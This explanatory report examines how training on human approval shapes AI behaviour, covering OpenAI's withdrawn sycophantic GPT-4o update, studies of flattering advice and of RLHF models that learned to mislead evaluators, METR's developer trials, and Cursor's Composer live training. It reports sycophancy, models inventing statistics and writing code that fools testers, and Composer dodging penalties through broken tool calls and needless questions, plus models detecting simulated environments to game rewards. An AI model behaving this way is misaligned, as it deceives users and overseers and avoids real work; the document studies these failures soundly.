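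The method that needed the least expert grading put the expert's criticism into the reward model's instructions, for example as a rubric. It achieved up to 35% of the full gain with 30 to 50 times fewer expert gradings, but for Haiku 4.5 it did no better than the uncorrected grader. Later revisions of the rubric also helped little, because by then training had produced stories that the reward model scored near the maximum regardless of its instructions.

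Retraining the reward model to reproduce the expert's criticism worked much better. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the full gain with up to 20 times fewer gradings, and the full gain with 3 times fewer. For plans, it achieved the full gain with 10 times fewer. The written comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores for stories led to overoptimisation within 200 steps after every update, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Comments explain why a story is good or bad, so the reward model is less likely to reward the wrong feature.

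Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Their expert, Claude, was also the final judge, so a story that appealed to a quirk of Claude's taste would count as a success. A human expert would present the same problem. Their written reasons could make a reward model better at predicting their approval without correcting anything they had missed.

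## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Part of the training had rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI published two explanations, and interviews with its employees later supplied some of the missing details.

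OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. The company's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes to the way it responds", but users found the changes more pronounced. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) wrote that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quotes the line "You are divine and chosen". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two explanations, OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

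Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### How the rewards combined

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, some for answers that are correct, safe or helpful and others for answers that users like. Its engineers test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model. The April update included changes to how OpenAI used feedback, what ChatGPT remembered from earlier conversations, and how recent the training data was. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

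OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not describe that signal or publish the weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how such a failure could happen. Suppose someone shares a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

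| Weight of primary reward | Weight of thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If three changes each take ten points from the primary reward's weight, the candid answer still scores higher when an engineer tests any one change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when all three are combined. Reinforcement learning then starts pushing the model towards flattery. A modest shift in the reward weights can therefore reverse the direction of training, even though nobody chose to reward flattery.

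### What each check reported

Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to launch |
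| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | The impressions of staff who talked to the model at length | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

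A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because its metrics were favourable. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three of its employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than "slightly off".

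### Why the A/B test favoured the flatterer

Part of the update's training rewarded user approval, and the A/B test then measured approval too. Users may approve of an answer because it solved their problem or because it flattered them, and the test could not have distinguished these cases even with more users.

OpenAI also used the A/B test to help choose the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company made many candidate versions and tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. The winner, called HH internally, was the version whose answers users preferred and that they were most likely to return to daily. As with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, picking the most popular candidate adds another round of selection for whatever pleases people. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered users, the A/B test would have tended to favor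 a more flattering one even without the thumbs reward. The daily return figures did not reveal the problem either, because people may return to a chatbot for its praise as well as its help.

Expert testers were better placed than ordinary users to notice flattery. They knew the Model Spec, so they could judge the model's behaviour against a written aim as well as by how much they enjoyed it. They also talked to the model at length, and people who try many ideas will notice if it calls them all brilliant, whereas they might believe the praise if they asked about only one idea of their own. The user with the cereal cafe could recognise flattery too, having deliberately chosen an idea that deserved no praise. Researchers use the same principle in controlled measurements of sycophancy.

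An A/B test can detect sycophancy if someone grades the conversations for it, as OpenAI did with its next model, so random assignment isn't the weakness here.

### How much the testers' success proves

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's explanation, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

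The testers were right this time, but their objection became famous because the launch went wrong. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to every faulty update and to three in ten of the sound ones. In 100 updates, they would object to 10 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so only 10 of their 37 objections (27%) would be correct. An objection would still be worth investigating, but a company that held back every update its testers objected to would lose nearly three good updates for each bad one it stopped.

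A month earlier, on 27 March, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and reported that early testers found the model better at understanding what they meant. This was apparently GG, the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Fortune reported, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. The early testers may not have been the people who later objected to HH, but informal testing caught the problem in HH and probably missed it in GG.

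### A tentative explanation and new rules

OpenAI called its account of the cause an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It has not published an experiment that retrains the model with one change removed at a time, which would show how much the thumbs reward mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a similar explanation, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked, but this also came from inside the company.

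GG, the March version, already had a reputation for sycophancy. OpenAI introduced the additional thumbs reward in April, so that reward can't explain sycophancy in GG. It more likely amplified an existing tendency. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but not with flattery that keeps pleasing them.

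The changes of procedure in the longer explanation rely less on satisfaction:

- Problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and unreliability, can now block a launch.
- OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence or imperfect measurements, even when an A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
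- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

### GPT-5 and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's testing, presented lower sycophancy as one of the model's main advances. According to the passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. This time OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in real conversations, not only whether users approved. In early A/B tests, its prevalence fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

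OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they count only the sycophancy that its graders recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually teach models a subtler kind.

Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The next month OpenAI released GPT-5.1, with a more conversational tone and new presets such as "Friendly" and "Quirky". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) quotes the company's aim of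 making ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to".

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that means 0.1% of everyone who uses ChatGPT on a given day, a number Hill and Valentino-DeVries put in the hundreds of millions, then at least a few hundred thousand people still chose it daily. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

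OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February. A petition to bring it back had nearly 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026). The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reported that some users had already started building their own substitutes.

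### Measurements and changes of tone through 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting the personality of its default models. The release notes record five such changes in the first five months of 2026:

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
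| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |

With the March release, OpenAI said that tone problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". The teasers resemble a fault that the Model Behavior team had found in HH, which was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI did not explain why the teasers had appeared.

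OpenAI also began to test for harms that approval ratings miss. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it consulted more than 170 mental health experts and created a test set for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that this work led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Later tests use simulated users who hold long conversations and react to what the model writes, because some problems appear only after many exchanges.

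In August 2026, the results of these tests conflicted with evidence from real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. However, an online experiment showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the difference.

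That decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because the online experiment measured the harm itself and the simulated conversations are deliberately harder than ordinary ones. But online experiments are poor at detecting rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful response, a group of 50,000 conversations will have about five. A model that gives harmful responses twice as often would produce about ten, and chance alone often causes a difference that large. OpenAI did not give the size of its experiment.

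### Two readings of the protests

Defenders of GPT-4o can point to specific uses that its replacement served badly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Users can reasonably care how a conversational product talks to them, which a test of mathematics or coding doesn't measure.

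Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Lai found the language of rights and consent in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts. People might have objected to losing any familiar tool without warning, so the protests aren't a reliable measure of how good GPT-4o was.

The opposing view is that the protests show a dependence the product had created. About 27% of the posts in Lai's sample expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, twice the share that mentioned practical dependence. One user who had named their chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the movement as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

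The April thumbs reward probably did little to create this attachment, because users had that version for only a few days. Earlier choices are more plausible causes. Model Behavior, the team whose vibe check caught the flattery in HH, had helped design the warmth that users later missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that, over several years, the team helped turn ChatGPT's voice from that of "a prudent robot" into that of a warm friend. OpenAI had also released an update in August 2024 because users tended to prefer it in experiments.

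There is evidence of harm in some cases, though attachment is not in itself a harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention GPT-4o specifically. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. These findings don't establish that the chatbot was the cause, since people who are already struggling may use it more.

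A larger analysis suggests that the two readings often describe the same people. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 36.7% mentioned trust and emotional continuity, 30.6% the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent. Of the posts that praised style or quality, 42% also mentioned trust or emotional continuity. These posts don't show whether the writers trusted GPT-4o because its answers were good, or thought the answers were good because they were attached to it.

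Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post, and neither measured whether those people were better off with GPT-4o. OpenAI nevertheless used the protests to help decide what to build, saying in its retirement notice that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality. If those users were describing real benefits, OpenAI corrected a mistake its tests had missed, but if they were describing an attachment, it designed the new models to satisfy a preference that its own product had helped create.

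## Experiments on whether people prefer answers that serve them worse

To distinguish benefit from attachment, researchers have to measure how much people approve of an answer separately from how much it helps them. Three studies have done this, covering advice about personal quarrels, answers to hard questions, and help with programming. In all three, people thought well of assistance that did worse by another measure.

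People can approve of a worse answer for different reasons. They may be wrong about a fact, such as whether a program works. They may know the facts but misjudge what is good for them. Or they may want something the researchers didn't measure, such as comfort or less tiring work, in which case they haven't made a mistake.

### Agreeable advice about quarrels

Someone in a park without bins hung their litter on a tree and asked whether that was all right. Fortune (2026) quotes a popular human reply on Reddit: "The lack of trash bins is not an oversight." The commenter added that visitors should take their litter home. The question appears in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study published in *Science*.

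The researchers gave 11 models 11,587 prompts of three kinds and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

- For 3,027 requests for advice, they had answers from Reddit users and newspaper-style advice columnists, who endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models did so 48 percentage points more often on average, or about 87% of the time. The Decoder reports that the gap ran from 38 points for Mistral-7B to 55 for Llama-17B.
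- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, people described a quarrel and asked whether they had behaved badly, and the forum had decided that they had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.
- Another 6,560 statements described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of them.

The study's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. That is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, so the 49% also appears to be a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed ordinary advice-seekers more than twice as often as people did.

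These rates count only replies that took a clear side. For the requests for advice, that left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. The forum comparison is also harsher on the models than it looks, because the researchers picked posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. Any second judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would seem to flatter people. The models are also old by now. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they tested them from March to August 2025.

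To test how agreement affects people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read an AI reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

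The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after agreement than after disagreement.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
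| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who discussed their own quarrels with a model that agreed with them felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than people whose model disagreed. They also trusted the model more. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those whose model had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose model had agreed.

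Part of the problem was that participants misjudged the agreeing model. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", although it would have agreed with whatever they had done. In the second experiment, agreement affected people's judgement more if they thought the adviser was objective. The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

It is less clear that agreement left people worse off. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the disagreeing model condemned participants whatever they had done. Some of their extra willingness to apologise may have come from undeserved guilt. The study has no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as mild approval, so it can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of blame. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone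 apologised or how the friendship fared.

### Wrong answers that won approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with correct answers, so the researchers could tell when people approved of an answer by mistake. They trained two small models, now long outdated, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and had people judge outputs from before and after the training without telling them which was which.

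One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in that time. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run tests.

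The researchers used three training rewards. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
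|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

These evaluators misjudged which answers were correct, and a preference for some other quality can't explain their errors. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Reduced effort can't explain the errors either, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the models' training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. But the trained reading model was better at inventing statistics and keeping its arguments consistent. The trained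 programming model wrote tangled code that often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for evaluators to find the error.

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious doubts about the cause. They examined the study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all. Neither the model nor its automatic grader had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except answers that sounded right.

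Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. With the full passages restored and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly rose, but it didn't fall as the reward went up, so the change of model or prompting mattered too. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

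The original study's first author replied that limiting the information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But the paper doesn't mention the cuts, and those earlier judges had other help. The evaluators still made the errors shown in the table, but the critique weakens the claim that ordinary preference training causes them. The study's own comparison also weakens that claim, since a model trained on true correctness gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

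### Developers who felt faster

The evaluators in that study judged strangers' tasks under time pressure. METR studied people who knew their work well and had time to do it properly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

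Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers misjudged AI's effect on how long their work took, even though their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible.

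The developers may also have wanted something other than speed. They could choose not to use AI even when the coin toss allowed it. Some reported that using it took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues list this trade of speed for ease as a possible factor but found no clear evidence that it explained the slowdown. Knowingly taking 71 minutes to make a task easier would be a reasonable choice, but these developers thought AI was also making them faster.

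METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates.

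METR's late 2025 developer productivity trial reportedly did not work because the developers had come to like AI too much. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates the speed-up from AI at 5% to 25%, depending on how one accounts for the missing tasks and developers.

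Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The developer found a slowdown believable with the older models, but much less so with the newer ones.

The follow-up overturned any general claim that AI slows down experienced programmers, but it didn't show that they had become better at judging its effect. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on how METR asked. One possible reason is that people use AI for quick jobs, such as building a dashboard, that they wouldn't otherwise have done. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more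 questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary for that month. This suggests that they value the tools for more than a mistaken impression of speed, but the evidence is weak because the question was hypothetical and METR used an AI model's estimates of the respondents' salaries.

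### Ratings given after the outcome

If people approve of worse answers because they lack a fact, developers could wait until people learn that fact before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that had access to every product's features, while customers had to ask about them. Training the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation can reward exaggeration, because the customer doesn't yet know whether, for example, a television has the promised resolution.

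Waiting for real purchases would be slow and expensive, so the researchers simulated them. After each conversation, a second language model played the customer. It chose what to buy, received information on whether the product met the customer's requirement, and then rated the chatbot. The chatbot can't raise this rating by making false promises, because the simulated outcome depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it.

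They then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on delayed ratings. Each person had a requirement to meet and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 twice, first after deciding whether to buy and again after those who bought had learned whether the product was suitable. The benefit score is 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price, 0 for buying nothing and -1 for an unsuitable product.

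| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Customers judged the two chatbots clearly differently once they learned the outcome. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the outcome did not correlate significantly with benefit.

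The shopping task suits this method unusually well because the missing fact is in the product description, where the customer is certain to see it. Waiting alone doesn't reveal such a fact. After METR's developers had finished all their tasks, their estimate of the time AI saved them had fallen only from 24% to 20%. They needed a comparison with the same work done without AI, which ordinary experience doesn't provide. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the later survey. They may have been better informed, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work.

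Delayed information is hard to define for advice about quarrels, because someone who never apologises doesn't find out how their friend would have responded, and any simulated response would be a guess. Training on delayed ratings also did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On one test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on delayed ratings 0.667.

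In one of their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like flattery less if they could recognise it, but they didn't test this.

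### Whose standard of benefit counts

One can reasonably object to calling any of this harm, because adults are entitled to prefer warmth. Someone who has just fallen out with a friend may want sympathy before criticism, and may know that they are asking for it. If researchers then mark the sympathetic answer down because a Reddit forum blamed the user, they replace the user's values with those of strangers. Cheng and colleagues partly concede this. Their human answers probably reflect American norms, and in the 2025 version they write that they aim to measure how common the behaviour is, not to define how a model should behave.

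In the first experiment, the agreeing and disagreeing replies were each written in two styles, one friendly and informal and the other neutral. Participants rated the agreeing replies more highly and felt more in the right after reading them, while the friendly style made no significant difference to either measure. A model could therefore be kind to people while telling them they were wrong.

The argument that people have a right to be agreed with is convincing when they know they are getting agreement, as when someone calls a loyal friend to complain. It is much less convincing when they believe they have consulted an impartial adviser, as many of these participants apparently did. Similarly, the developers could reasonably prefer easier work, but they couldn't choose it over speed while they believed they had both.

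One test that respects people's own values is to ask whether they would still approve if they knew what they were missing. The shoppers mostly wouldn't have, and the evaluators had no reason to, since they were paid to be right. But the researchers had assigned both groups their goals, which left little room for a conflict of values. In these studies, nobody asked this question of people receiving personal advice, where the dispute over pleasantness matters most.

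Even a fully informed user's approval would not account for how the advice affects other people. When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, only the user rates the answer. If agreeable advice means that the friend doesn't get a deserved apology, it harms the friend, even if the user is entitled to prefer it.

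## Cursor's Composer: training a coding model on its users' reactions

Programmers often find out within an hour whether an AI model has helped them, because they run its code. Cursor, the company whose editor most of METR's developers used, turns its users' reactions into training rewards for its own coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning).

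Almost everything known about this training comes from Cursor, which sells the model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, in a share deal that valued the company at $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor's editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but Composer kept its name.

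### The five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding models on simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues write that a simulation can reproduce the user's computer fairly well, but not the user. They therefore train on real sessions:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer through Auto, a setting in which the editor picks the model.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts users' reactions into rewards.
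3. It adjusts the model towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards.
4. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and repeats the process.

A cycle takes about five hours. A slower cycle would train the model on reactions to an older version of itself, which Jackson and colleagues say increases the risk of overoptimisation.

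Cursor had already used live training for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, -0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p - 0.25(1 - p), or p - 0.25, so the model gets the most reward by showing nothing when p is below 25%. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

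For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports an A/B test in which edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the number of users, the margins of error or the starting rates. If the changes are relative, a dissatisfied-reply rate of 20%, for example, would have fallen to about 19.4%. That could still be a worthwhile gain, since Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

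Persistence and follow-up messages are also the kind of reaction Cursor trains on, so the test probably measured much the same thing that training targeted, as with the thumbs ratings for GPT-4o. Latency is more separate from the training target, although a model can also become faster by doing less.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written.

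Cursor has not published Composer's reward values, so this table uses Tab's. The table is for a hypothetical task on which the model would succeed one time in ten, so the average reward for trying is 0.1 × 0.75 - 0.9 × 0.25 = -0.15.

| What the model does | Average reward before the repair | Average reward after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the edit | -0.15 | -0.15 |
| Makes a broken tool call | No score (discarded) | -0.25 |
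| Asks a needless question | 0 | -0.20 (invented penalty) |

Discarded examples have no direct effect on training, so broken calls were never directly rewarded. But every scored failure made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken calls presumably became a growing share of the model's responses to those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the table, trying is then always at least as good as making a broken call, because even a hopeless attempt averages no less than -0.25.

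Questions are harder to deal with because some of them are useful. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, and has said only that it modified the reward function to stabilise this behaviour. A penalty like the one in the table would not rule out good questions. If the user's answer raised the chance of success from 10% to 70%, the edit that followed would earn 0.45 on average, or 0.25 after the penalty, while guessing without asking would earn -0.15.

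With Tab's reward values, editing would again raise the expected reward on any task with a better than 25% chance of success. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in Composer's actual reward meant the incentive never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the decline through monitoring.

Both systems gave the model zero reward when it did not act. This was deliberate for Tab, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none, but a user who asks Composer to fix code needs it fixed.

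### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the software that collects reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that it is harder for the model to cheat successfully, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score. They write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it leads to a better model by definition, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

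In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions leaves no simulated environment to detect. Programmers can also run the code before they react, so their reactions can reflect the outcome as well as their first impression.

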